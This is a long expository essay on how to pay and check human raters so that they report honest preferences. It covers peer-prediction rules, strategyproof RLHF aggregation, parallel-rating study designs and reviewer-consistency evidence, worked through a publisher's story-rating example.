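Rewarding matches can also discourage people from reporting unpopular opinions, even when nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose the publisher asks readers whether they like a single story, and readers like 75 per cent of the stories it sends out. Someone who likes the story expects another reader to like it with probability 0.8, and someone who dislikes it still expects this with probability 0.6. If a match pays 1 and other readers answer honestly, a reader who dislikes the story would earn 0.4 on average by admitting it and 0.6 by claiming to like it, so honesty isn't an equilibrium.

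### Paying for what an answer predicts

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a rule that makes honest rating strictly a rater's best choice when the other raters are honest, without checking anyone's answers against the truth. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), it was the first rule to do this.

Their rule treats each answer as a forecast of what another rater will say and pays for the forecast's accuracy. It uses a proper scoring rule, a payment formula that gives forecasters the highest expected payment when they state the probability they believe. One such formula pays 1 minus the squared error. In the example, the publisher would read "like" as a forecast that the next reader will like the story with probability 0.8, and "dislike" as a forecast of 0.6.

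The reader who disliked the story believes the right probability is 0.6. If she says she disliked it, she expects a payment of 1 − (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.76. If she claims to like it, she expects 1 − (0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8²) = 0.72. A reader who liked the story expects 0.84 for saying so and 0.80 for denying it. Both now do best by being honest if other readers are honest, and the publisher could multiply the payments if a difference of 0.04 seemed too small to motivate anyone.

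But two raters who say "like" to everything would each earn 0.96, while honest raters would average 0.82. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that when two raters judge one item with two possible answers, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium based only on their answers also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. The publisher must also know 0.8 and 0.6 in advance, which Gao and colleagues consider extremely unrealistic.

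Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the need to know them. Each rater gives an answer and predicts what share of the other raters will give each answer. The rule rewards accurate predictions and answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the raters predicted on average. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares, so it is positive when the answer is more common than predicted and negative when it is less common.

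Honesty works here because people's own reactions influence what they expect of others. The reader who disliked the story expects 40 per cent of readers to dislike it. She knows that people who liked it will predict only 20 per cent, so she expects the average prediction to be about 28 per cent. She therefore expects "dislike" to be surprisingly common and "like" to be less common than predicted. A reader who liked the story expects 80 per cent of readers to like it and an average prediction of about 76 per cent, so he expects "like" to be surprisingly common. Both do best by telling the truth, even the one in the minority.

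The method also lets Daniel report which story he enjoyed separately from which one he expects others to choose, so he has less reason to give his forecast in place of his own preference.

Its guarantee requires a very large number of raters (strictly, an infinite number), though Gao and colleagues describe later versions that work with three or more. One of these takes another rater's prediction, raises or lowers it according to Ruth's answer, and pays Ruth for how well the adjusted prediction forecasts a third rater's answer. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that any such method will be widely adopted, because the questions are cumbersome and people reason poorly about probabilities.

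Experiments with human raters had produced mixed results by 2016. Gao and colleagues list three in which participants answered truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A favourable study from 2014 allowed many possible answers, so participants would have found it harder to settle on the same one. The comparisons used to train language models often have only two possible answers, which makes collusion easier.

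### Subtracting agreement on different items

A payment rule that considers a rater's answers to several pairs together can detect a rater who always picks left. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) addresses how to pay for effort when the requester can't observe the right answer or how hard anyone worked. Shnayder and colleagues describe Dasgupta and Ghosh's solution in detail.

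Suppose Owen and Ruth both judge pair 1, Owen alone judges pair 2 and Ruth alone judges pair 3. Each gains 1 if they give the same answer to pair 1, and each loses 1 if Owen's answer to pair 2 matches Ruth's answer to pair 3. They don't know which pairs will be used for the bonus and which for the penalty. On average, each earns their rate of agreement on the same pair minus their rate of agreement on different pairs.

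| What both raters do | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and answer honestly | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Always pick left | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always pick the longer story | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rater who always picks left now earns nothing. The average payment is the numerator of Cohen's kappa, so in effect the rule pays raters for agreeing more often than chance would predict.

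When there are two possible answers and raters' opinions are positively correlated, honest raters earn more than they could by distorting their opinions in any way except one. If both raters reversed every answer, they would earn the same as honest raters, but this would take some coordination.

Star ratings are more difficult. A rater who thinks an essay deserves one star out of five can reasonably expect others to give it one or two. Two raters can therefore earn more by agreeing to report one star whenever they think an essay deserves one or two. Shnayder and colleagues looked for this pattern in 325,523 grades that students on 17 online courses gave one another. The guarantee for the original rule applied to only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and to none of those with more.

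Their own rule, correlated agreement, counts two answers as a match whenever one makes the other more likely, so four stars from Ruth and five from Daniel might match. Under this rule, no strategy pays more than honesty, and raters who ignore the items earn zero on average. Two raters and three items can be enough if the requester already knows which answers make each other more likely. Otherwise, the requester can estimate this from a large number of ratings.

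These results depend on raters having similar opinions, which is a serious limitation when the subject is taste. Two honest raters from the public that divides 60 to 40 on every pair agree 52 per cent of the time on the same pair and, with left and right shuffled, 50 per cent of the time on different pairs. Each therefore earns 0.02 per pair for reading carefully, a tenth of what the first pair of honest raters earned. A reader whose taste matches the other rater's only 30 per cent of the time loses 0.2 per pair by being honest and could gain 0.2 by always choosing the story she liked less.

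The guarantees also concern average payments, and Shnayder and colleagues assume that raters care only about the average. That assumption fails if a platform bans anyone whose score drops below zero. After one round of three pairs, an honest rater in the first example has a score of −1 with probability 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. Two raters who always pick left never score below zero. Scoring more pairs before banning anyone would make honest raters less likely to be banned, but a cautious rater might still prefer to always pick left.

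*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* seeks a stronger guarantee, stochastic dominance, under which honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as the alternative. Honesty would then suit anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whether or not they care about their average score. The paper concentrates on relatively simple agreement-based scores because the guarantee requires them.

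### Agreement on a cheap feature

Raters who always pick the longer story still earn 0.5, more than twice what honest readers earn. The subtraction doesn't remove their advantage because their answers vary from pair to pair, just as honest answers do.

Gao and colleagues prove that no formula can solve this problem for every set of items if it uses only the raters' answers and works without advance knowledge of how opinions are distributed. Suppose a feature that raters can see at a glance, such as length, varies in exactly the same statistical pattern as their careful opinions. The formula can't distinguish answers based on the feature from answers based on reading, so it pays the same for both on average. Since reading takes effort, every rater would be better off if they all used the feature.

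Shnayder and colleagues accept that raters may use features that the requester never meant them to judge. Under their rule, raters have no reason to switch to such a shortcut if honest reading pays more than the best one available. Honest reading will pay more if honest opinions are strongly correlated and vary enough from item to item.

The condition is very demanding for a choice between two stories. The rule pays at most 0.5 on average, and honest raters earn that only if they never disagree. Raters can also earn 0.5 by choosing according to any visible feature that they both see in the same way and that favours left and right equally often, such as length or which title comes first in the alphabet. Gao and colleagues observe that names can often serve this purpose.

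Raters still have to settle on the same shortcut. If Owen picks by length while Ruth reads honestly, he earns 0 instead of 0.2. Two strangers might not think of alphabetical order, but length is a more obvious choice. The guides that Venezuelan workers shared could easily spread a less obvious one. The publisher can make shortcuts harder by hiding the titles and matching the lengths, but it has to anticipate which feature raters will use.

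### Checking a few answers

A requester who can get some trustworthy ratings can also pay raters for agreeing with them. Gao and colleagues had peer grading in mind, where a teaching assistant can mark a few of the essays that students have graded. Two schemes pay students for agreeing with the assistant on those essays. For the rest, one uses peer prediction and the other, which is simpler, pays a flat amount.

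Gao and colleagues prove that the first scheme needs more checks, even though it draws on more information. Their proof covers every rule they knew of that works without advance knowledge of opinions.

In the publisher's example, suppose a trusted reader agrees with honest raters 70 per cent of the time, so honest rating earns 0.2 on a checked pair and picking by length earns 0. Reading costs each rater 0.05 per pair. If unchecked pairs earn a flat payment, honest rating is worthwhile once the publisher checks a quarter of all pairs, because 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. If unchecked pairs come under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honest raters earn 0.15 per pair after the cost of reading, while raters who all pick by length earn 0.5. The publisher then has to check 70 per cent of all pairs before honest raters earn as much as raters who all pick by length.

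If the publisher multiplied all the payments by ten, the share of pairs it had to check would fall from 25 to 2.5 per cent with the simpler flat payment, but only from 70 to 61 per cent with the peer bonus. The peer bonus gives raters a reason not to read when others don't, and the checks have to overcome it. With the flat payment, Owen's earnings don't depend on other raters. Gao and colleagues say that a grading system of this kind, which they had built themselves, worked well over three years in a large class.

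It is less clear who could do the teaching assistant's job when the question is one of taste. If the publisher checks answers against its editor's preferences, raters will learn to guess what the editor likes, as Gonzalo did with his requesters. The trusted ratings would have to come from a sample of readers whose honesty the publisher had established some other way, perhaps by watching them read. Even then, a rater with unusual taste would lose money on the checked pairs, so such checks suit a factual question or a stated standard much better than a survey of taste.

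### When a rater wants a particular result

All these payment rules assume that raters don't care which item wins. Shnayder and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Their rules therefore don't cover someone who, in their example, misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers.

A bonus for honest rating must be large enough to outweigh a rater's stake in the result. Suppose the agent for the author of A earns £1,000 if the publisher chooses A, and she sits on a panel with two raters who judge by taste. In the model where such raters pick the majority's favourite 80 per cent of the time, the other two will split 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and the agent's vote then decides the result. A vote for A is therefore worth £320 to her on average. If she prefers B, a bonus of a few pounds won't persuade her to say so, and the publisher would have to offer a larger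 one to every rater because it doesn't know who has a stake.

The alternative is to change how the ratings are combined. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do. This is a stronger condition than equilibrium, which requires only that honesty be the best reply to particular behaviour by the others.

Taking the median instead of the average can make a method strategyproof in simple cases. Suppose five readers say how many pages a chapter should have, and their real wishes are 10, 12, 15, 18 and 20. The average and the median are both 15. If the reader who wants 20 pages says 45, the average rises to the 20 he wants, but the median stays at 15. If he says a number below 15, the median moves further from 20.

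*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to RLHF. In its model, each rater gives positive or negative weights to certain features of an AI system's outputs. The developer sees only the raters' choices between outputs, estimates the weights from those choices, and trains the system to maximise the raters' average satisfaction. Raters may answer as if their weights were different from their true ones.

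They first show that two recent methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. In one example, two raters judge two possible answers on two features, which we can call warmth and detail. Answer *a* has 0.5 of each, while answer *b* has 0.75 of warmth and no detail. The first rater cares only about warmth and the second only about detail. If both are honest, *a* wins with a total satisfaction of 1.0 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes warmth, her apparent satisfaction with *a* falls to zero and *b* wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Her real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Ordinary reward models may be open to similar tactics, since they rank answers much like the Borda count, a voting rule that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) discuss in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

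One strategic rater can do far more damage in the worst case. The following example adds numbers to a construction by Kleine Buening and colleagues. Ten raters each get a satisfaction of about 1 from answer *a* and nothing from answer *b*. An eleventh gets nothing from *a* and 0.01 from *b*. Answer *b* is also full of exclamation marks, which none of the raters care about. If the eleventh rater pretends to love exclamation marks with a strength of 10, *b* narrowly wins, and the group's total satisfaction falls from about 10 to 0.01. She can convey that strength by choosing the answer with more exclamation marks almost every time, because the model infers a strong preference from consistent choices.

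This example depends on her being able to claim a preference as strong as the other ten's combined. If each of them also cared about *a* with a strength of 10, her exaggeration would change nothing. The proof shows that the method doesn't always protect against a single rater, but it doesn't estimate how often a real rater could do this or would try. A rater can also ruin the result for everyone else while gaining little, in this case only 0.01.

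### The price of full protection

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a fully strategyproof method achieves only one *k*th of the best possible average satisfaction, where *k* is the number of raters.

The proof relies on a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. If a voting rule can produce at least three results and nobody can ever gain by misreporting, it must always pick the result that one particular voter prefers. Suppose an RLHF method follows the first of ten raters in this way. She values answer *a* at 1 and answer *b* at just under 1, while the other nine value *b* at 1 and *a* at 0. The method picks *a*, which gives an average satisfaction of 0.1, although *b* would have given almost 1.

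Picking the decisive rater by lottery doesn't help in the worst case. If each of the ten has a different favourite but all share the same close second choice, the lottery picks one rater's favourite instead of the compromise that would have pleased everyone. A method that only chooses between two fixed results can also be strategyproof, but both results may be bad.

This is a worst-case bound, and the loss depends on how much the raters disagree. If they all prefer the same answer, following any one of them loses nothing. The loss is therefore largest when combining their preferences matters most.

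### What a median can protect

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this bound by adding an assumption and settling for approximate protection. They call their algorithm the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that makes a rater's observed choices most probable.

The algorithm estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. For every policy, meaning every way the AI system could behave, it then calculates how well the policy would do with the least favourable weights within the margins of error. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

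If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by misreporting them. Because it has to estimate them from a limited number of choices, some incentive to misreport remains. The upper limit on a rater's gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each rater makes, so four times as many comparisons would halve it. The comparisons must also cover all the policies that a misreport might lead to. Otherwise a rater could exploit features that the comparisons barely cover.

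A second guarantee limits how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy, the limit is:

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Here *d* is the number of features. More raters reduce the first term, which comes from using a median instead of an average, but they increase the second, which comes from errors in estimating the weights. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, so the total number of comparisons is eight times as large.

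The added assumption is that the AI system can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Raters then in effect vote separately on whether to have more or less of each feature, and a rater who wants more warmth can only hurt herself by asking for less. The assumption fails in the example of warmth and detail, where the system can add warmth only by giving up detail. Real answers often involve such trade-offs, for instance between brevity and completeness.

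The preprint's proof that the algorithm approaches the best policy as raters are added also has a gap. It assumes that the median weight converges on the average weight, which is true if raters' weights are spread symmetrically but not in general. Suppose 60 per cent of raters slightly dislike jokes, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 per cent love them, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, so a system that maximised average satisfaction would tell as many jokes as it could. The median weight is −0.1, so the algorithm would tell as few as possible, however many honest raters took part. The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly raters feel, even when they are sincere.

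Even a perfectly strategyproof method wouldn't show the publisher what the agent for the author of A thinks of the two stories. With only two options, a simple majority vote is already strategyproof, because nobody can help their preferred option by voting against it. The agent votes for A because she will collect £1,000 if it wins. Her vote is truthful in the sense that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, since it reports the result she wants. A strategyproof method would stop her exaggerating how much she wants that result, but it would give her no reason to leave her commission out of her answer.

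## How can a study separate taste from other motives?

Even if a publisher can't pay an agent to ignore her commission, it can find out how much difference commissions make by having separate panels rate the same stories independently, under conditions that differ in a known way, and comparing the results. Such a study can be called a "parallel-rating design", though this is not an established technical term.

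In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that researchers should measure a trait by several dissimilar methods, since scores from two similar questionnaires may match only because the questionnaires are alike. A parallel-rating design applies the same logic, with raters' motives in place of methods. If readers on a flat fee and agents on commission rank the stories the same way, the commissions are unlikely to explain the ranking. The publisher can vary the raters' stakes, their pay, the question or the occasion.

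### Panels with different stakes

Comparing people who have a stake with people who don't may not separate taste from other motives, because the two groups usually differ in other ways too. Agents earn a commission, but they also read far more fiction than most readers and may honestly like different stories. A gap between the two panels could therefore come from their tastes instead of the commission.

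Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, avoided this problem by comparing reviews of 2,931 American hotels on two travel websites, collected in October 2011. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked a night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. A hotel owner could therefore post false reviews much more cheaply on TripAdvisor.

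The average hotel scored 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia. The sites may attract different travellers, so this gap alone isn't evidence of cheating. Comparing hotels whose owners have more to gain from cheating with hotels whose owners have less wouldn't be enough either, because the hotels may differ in quality. Mayzlin and colleagues combined the two comparisons by testing whether the gap between the sites was wider where somebody had a stronger incentive to cheat. If TripAdvisor users are harder to please, that affects the gap for both groups of hotels and cancels out when the gaps are compared.

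Independent hotels with small owners should have the strongest incentive to post false reviews. If a company owns 41 hotels, a false review benefits only one of them, but its exposure may hurt all 41.

The results fit this reasoning. Mayzlin and colleagues compared isolated hotels with those that had an independent, small-owner hotel within half a kilometre. The share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, was 4.7 percentage points higher for hotels with such a neighbour. For a hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, the average number, that is about six extra bad reviews. Independent hotels with small owners also had about seven more five-star reviews than chain hotels with large owners.

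Taste could explain the extra praise for independent hotels on TripAdvisor, whose users may like them more than Expedia users do, but it is a poor explanation for the extra criticism of neighbouring hotels. Travellers would have to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door. Mayzlin and colleagues also found that a hotel's own type of ownership had no significant effect on its bad reviews, and that its neighbours' ownership had no significant effect on its five-star reviews. This pattern would be expected if owners praise their own hotels and attack their rivals.

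The method can't show which reviews are false, and it estimates only the difference in cheating between kinds of hotel, not the total. A publisher who used it could learn that commissions add ten points to story A's vote, but not which agents had been dishonest.

### Changing the pay or the question

Random assignment solves the problem of comparing different kinds of people. A publisher can't easily assign agents' commissions at random, but it can randomly assign payment rules to readers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it pays a random half of 200 readers a flat fee and promises the rest a bonus for matching the majority. Story A gets 58 per cent of the votes in the flat-fee group and 81 per cent in the bonus group. Because chance decided who got which rule, the bonus probably caused the 23-point gap, give or take about 12 points. Röttger and colleagues likewise assigned raters at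 random to different instructions about hate speech.

Such an experiment can't detect pressures that affect both groups. If all 200 readers suspect that the publisher wants A to win, both percentages will be too high, and the gap between them won't reveal the error.

The publisher can also ask several questions about the same pair of stories: "Which do you like?", "Which would most people like?" and "Which would sell?" Daniel, who didn't much like either story, might decline to say which he likes but choose A as the one that would sell. Ruth would say she likes A but might have no idea which would sell. If the publisher had asked only which story is "better", they would have appeared to agree.

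A reader who is asked all three questions and has just said she likes A may be reluctant to say that most people would prefer B, and she may in any case judge other people's tastes by her own. The publisher could instead ask each reader only one of the questions, chosen at random. It would then learn how the answers differ on average, but not whether Daniel's two answers would differ. Neither version would expose the agent who represents A's author, because the agent can answer "A" to every question.

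### Asking the same person twice

The cheapest design compares each rater's judgments with her own earlier ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI assistants should use what they remember about people, asked participants which of two answers they would prefer to receive. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better".

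It would be a mistake to conclude that a third of the choices were meaningless. Someone who picks her favourite with probability 0.8 each time will repeat herself in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, of cases. She has a real preference, though any single answer may misreport it. (The participants could also answer "about the same", so this calculation is only a rough guide.)

Having raters judge the same pairs twice also limits how much agreement to expect between them. If each rater's leanings are stable and all other variation in their answers is independent chance, two raters can't, on average, match each other more often than they match themselves. Suppose the members of a panel match one another on 85 per cent of pairs on Monday, but a week later repeat only 68 per cent of their own answers. Either something temporary, such as a suggested answer on the form, pushed them all the same way on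 Monday, or their opinions have changed since.

Showing the same pair in reverse order tests for another habit, choosing by position. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters had no overall tendency to choose the first or the second response. But some raters may favour the left and others the right, and these habits would cancel out in the total. The publisher would do better to show each rater some pairs in both orders, which would reveal whether Owen, for example, always picked left.

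Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to run such tests before combining ratings for RLHF. They argue that people often answer without holding any opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude, or form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They looked for signs of this in two public datasets. People rated AI systems' answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests to an AI system in PluriHarms, both on a 100-point scale.

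Some people scored the same or nearly the same text very differently. One person in PRISM gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. One person in PluriHarms rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm and a reworded version of the request 0.

The overall figures are less extreme. Ghafouri and colleagues counted two scores from one rater as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Raters were inconsistent on 20 per cent of matching or very similar pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure is too high as a measure of error, because four of the seven pairs of requests differed in how much harm they could do. For the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, about 29 per cent of the scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17 per cent by more than 30.

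Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored the same material differently. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes and 14 to preferences made up on the spot. In one case, an AI system gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the rater scored it at 87 and later at 54. They counted this as a preference made up on the spot because a reader could see the answer as either balanced or evasive. These classifications depend on the researchers' own view of what a person could reasonably have an opinion about. The 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

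### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

According to the paper's summary, filtering out the least consistent raters in PluriHarms changes the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests and shifts the average score by 13.2 points. The detailed results support a weaker claim, because the 13.2 points are the difference between the average scores of the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

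The changed verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 requests, and panels drawn from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The choice of raters affects the verdict, but the reversals don't show which half is right.

Ghafouri and colleagues also use "inconsistent" in a different sense. They measured how much a rater's scores varied among requests on one theme, relative to how much they varied among randomly chosen requests, rather than whether repeated answers matched. A rater who scores every request on a theme at around 95 will therefore count as consistent, while one who carefully distinguishes mild requests from grave ones may not. This may partly explain why the more consistent raters saw more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains unknown whether filtering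 or weighting raters by this measure produces a better reward model.

Repeating a few items is still well worth the money. For a job with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, they calculate that repeating 5 per cent of the ratings would add $250 to the $5,000 bill. They recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items for each rater.

But a rater with a steady motive will pass every consistency test. The agent for the author of A will choose A today and next week, whatever the order of the options or the wording of the question. A related problem, which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, is that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable, even if the developer meant something else.

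Filtering readers by consistency could make a panel worse. In the publisher's model, a reader who judges by taste gives the same answer twice 68 per cent of the time, while a reader with a stake in A, who says A with probability 0.95, repeats an answer about 90 per cent of the time. A publisher who kept the more consistent half of a mixed panel would therefore keep mostly readers with a stake. Asking the same question again helps to distinguish opinions from guesses, but the publisher can separate taste from interest only by changing the readers' stakes.

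### How much do two panels share?

Once two panels have rated the same stories, the publisher needs a way to measure how far they agree. Generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. Suppose five readers on a flat fee and five sales representatives, whose commission depends on which stories the publisher prints, all score the same 60 stories. Each score is then a sum:

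score = overall average + rater + story + story × condition + remainder

The rater term reflects how generous a person is in general, and it doesn't affect how they rank the stories. The story term is the part of a story's score that both panels share. The term "story × condition" is what the members of one panel have in common about a story but the other panel does not, for instance because commission makes the representatives favour thrillers. The remainder covers each person's individual taste and any slips. In this constructed example, a panel's average scores vary as follows:

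| Source of variance in a panel's average scores | Five raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Story × condition | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Remainder | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With five raters, each panel has a reliability of (0.4 + 0.4) / 1.0, or 0.8. This is the expected correlation between its average scores and those of another panel of the same kind. The correlation between the readers' average scores and the representatives' is only 0.4 / 1.0, or 0.4.

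Part of that shortfall is just noise, since two imperfect measurements can't correlate perfectly even if they measure the same thing. Charles Spearman published the standard correction in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of panel 1 × reliability of panel 2)

Here that gives 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other set accounts for. Each panel agrees well within itself, yet the settled opinions of one account for only a quarter of the variation in the other's. (The story term makes up half of each panel's settled opinion. The predictable share is smaller because the readers' scores mix that half with opinions that the representatives don't share.)

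An agreement score from either panel alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because it counts both "story" and "story × condition" as agreement. Adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't help either. With ten in each panel, reliability rises to 0.89 and the observed correlation to 0.44, but the corrected correlation stays at 0.5.

Researchers can use the same figures to design the next study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that estimates of the sources of variance can be used to project how precise a different design would be, and so to choose how many raters, items and occasions to pay for. It recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variance lies. Suppose the publisher can afford 20 raters. The story term makes up 47 per cent of the variance in their average scores if all 20 work under one condition,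 but 73 per cent if they work in four panels of five, with four unrelated motives.

This type of analysis also suits comparisons between human and machine raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to 30 students' writing, scored by two human raters and seven AI raters. The study treated the individual raters as samples from larger groups, but the two types of rater as fixed, because it was comparing those types. The publisher should likewise treat its five readers as a sample of readers in general, but the flat fee and the commission as the two fixed conditions it is comparing.

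The corrected correlation can be quite imprecise. With 60 stories, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true one from about 0.16 to 0.59, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.74, even if the publisher knew the reliabilities exactly. If the publisher underestimates the reliabilities, the corrected figure will be too high and can even exceed 1.

Low agreement between the panels also doesn't show which one departed from taste. If the five readers are honest and typical, the publisher should follow them even where the representatives disagree. High agreement wouldn't prove that both panels judged by taste, since both might have used the same shortcut.

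### Two committees, the same papers

Before blaming commissions for a gap between two panels, the publisher should know how much two panels of the same kind would differ. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has measured this twice with its own reviewers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the experiment they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 (26 per cent) of the 166 papers that completed the process. The first committee accepted 43 papers, and the second accepted only 22 of those.

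Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version from 2021, with 882 papers and committees that didn't know about the experiment. The committees disagreed on 23.0 per cent of papers. Two committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1 per cent. Either committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If borderline disagreements count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls to 16.0 per cent.

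For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite unanimous decisions. Anyone who saw only one committee would have taken its unanimity as strong evidence about the paper. The reviewers were unpaid and randomly assigned to the committees, so different stakes are an unlikely explanation. Discussion didn't bring the committees much closer. The correlation between their average scores rose only from 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews to 0.586 at the end.

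Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance of the 2014 scores. They attributed 1.28 to the paper, 0.24 to how generous each reviewer was in general, and 1.27 to each reviewer's own opinion of the particular paper. After removing the differences in generosity, reviewers' own opinions accounted for about half of the remaining variance. They calculate that the committees' scores should have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, close to the 0.55 they observed.

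That calculation seems to understate the correlation their model predicts. It applies to two single reviewers, but the observed 0.55 is the correlation between committee averages, and each paper had at least three reviewers. Averaging three opinions cuts the variance of the personal part to a third, so the model predicts a correlation of about 0.75. The observed figure is about three standard errors lower.

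One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the paper and came to share opinions that the other committee didn't. Nine in ten papers had only one committee, and for those the model can't separate a committee's shared opinion from the paper's merit. If 0.75 is the right reliability, the corrected correlation between the committees is 0.55 / 0.75, or about 0.73. So even randomly formed committees may develop some shared opinions of their own if their members talk to each other.

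The publisher can allow for this by hiring two panels of readers on a flat fee alongside the sales representatives, and by having everyone rate separately. If the two panels' ratings correlate at 0.8 with each other but at 0.4 with the representatives' ratings, something about being a representative affects the ratings. If all three correlations are about 0.5, the commission probably has little effect.

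Agreement between the committees wouldn't have proved that they chose well, so Cortes and Lawrence also counted how often other researchers had cited the papers by 2021. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations, which suggests that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

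### The same answer for different reasons

A researcher can ask raters for their reasons instead of inferring motives by comparing panels. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, did this for natural language inference, a task in which raters read a short text and decide whether a further statement is true, false or could be either. They recruited 48 English speakers and collected at least ten explanations for each of 122 items. On 16 of the items (about 13 per cent), people chose the same label for very different reasons.

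In one item, a speaker says they are sick of winter because everything looks dead, and raters judge the statement "I'm so sick of summer." Two raters called it false, one because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. They could easily disagree on a similar item. If the statement had been "I'm so sick of autumn", the first rater would presumably still have called it false, while the second might have said it could be either.

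Jiang and colleagues chose most of their items from those on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the figure of 13 per cent isn't a general rate. *LiTEx* (2025) found a much higher figure on the same kind of task. It sorted explanations for 1,002 items into eight types of reasoning, such as relying on the meaning of a word or on general knowledge. For 613 of them (61.2 per cent), the explanations for a single label included more than one type.

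The two figures measure different things, because Jiang and colleagues' raters explained labels they had chosen themselves, while the writers in *LiTEx* justified labels they had been given. The 61.2 per cent therefore shows how often several kinds of reasoning can support one answer, not how often raters reached it in different ways. Stated reasons also need checking, since people can evidently write a sensible defence of an answer they didn't choose. An agent who picked A for her commission could easily justify the choice by praising its prose.

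A fixed list of reasons is easier to analyse but may reveal little. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, participants explained each choice between two responses by ticking "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" or "other". The link between the reasons participants ticked and how often they agreed fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

A study can also infer raters' reasons from their choices. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters compared pairs of narratives written by language models. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with an average alpha of 0.070, though all seven agreed on a few pairs in which one text was clearly better. The researchers estimated how strongly each rater's judgements of particular qualities predicted that rater's overall preference. They concluded that raters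 often noticed the same features but weighted them differently, with some valuing a clear narrative over emotional immediacy and others the reverse.

Comparing raters' choices with the marks they give each quality doesn't require them to know their own reasons, but it can still mislead. Someone who likes a story may give it high marks for everything, so a quality that predicts her choice may not have caused it. With only seven raters, the study treats the patterns it found among them as exploratory.

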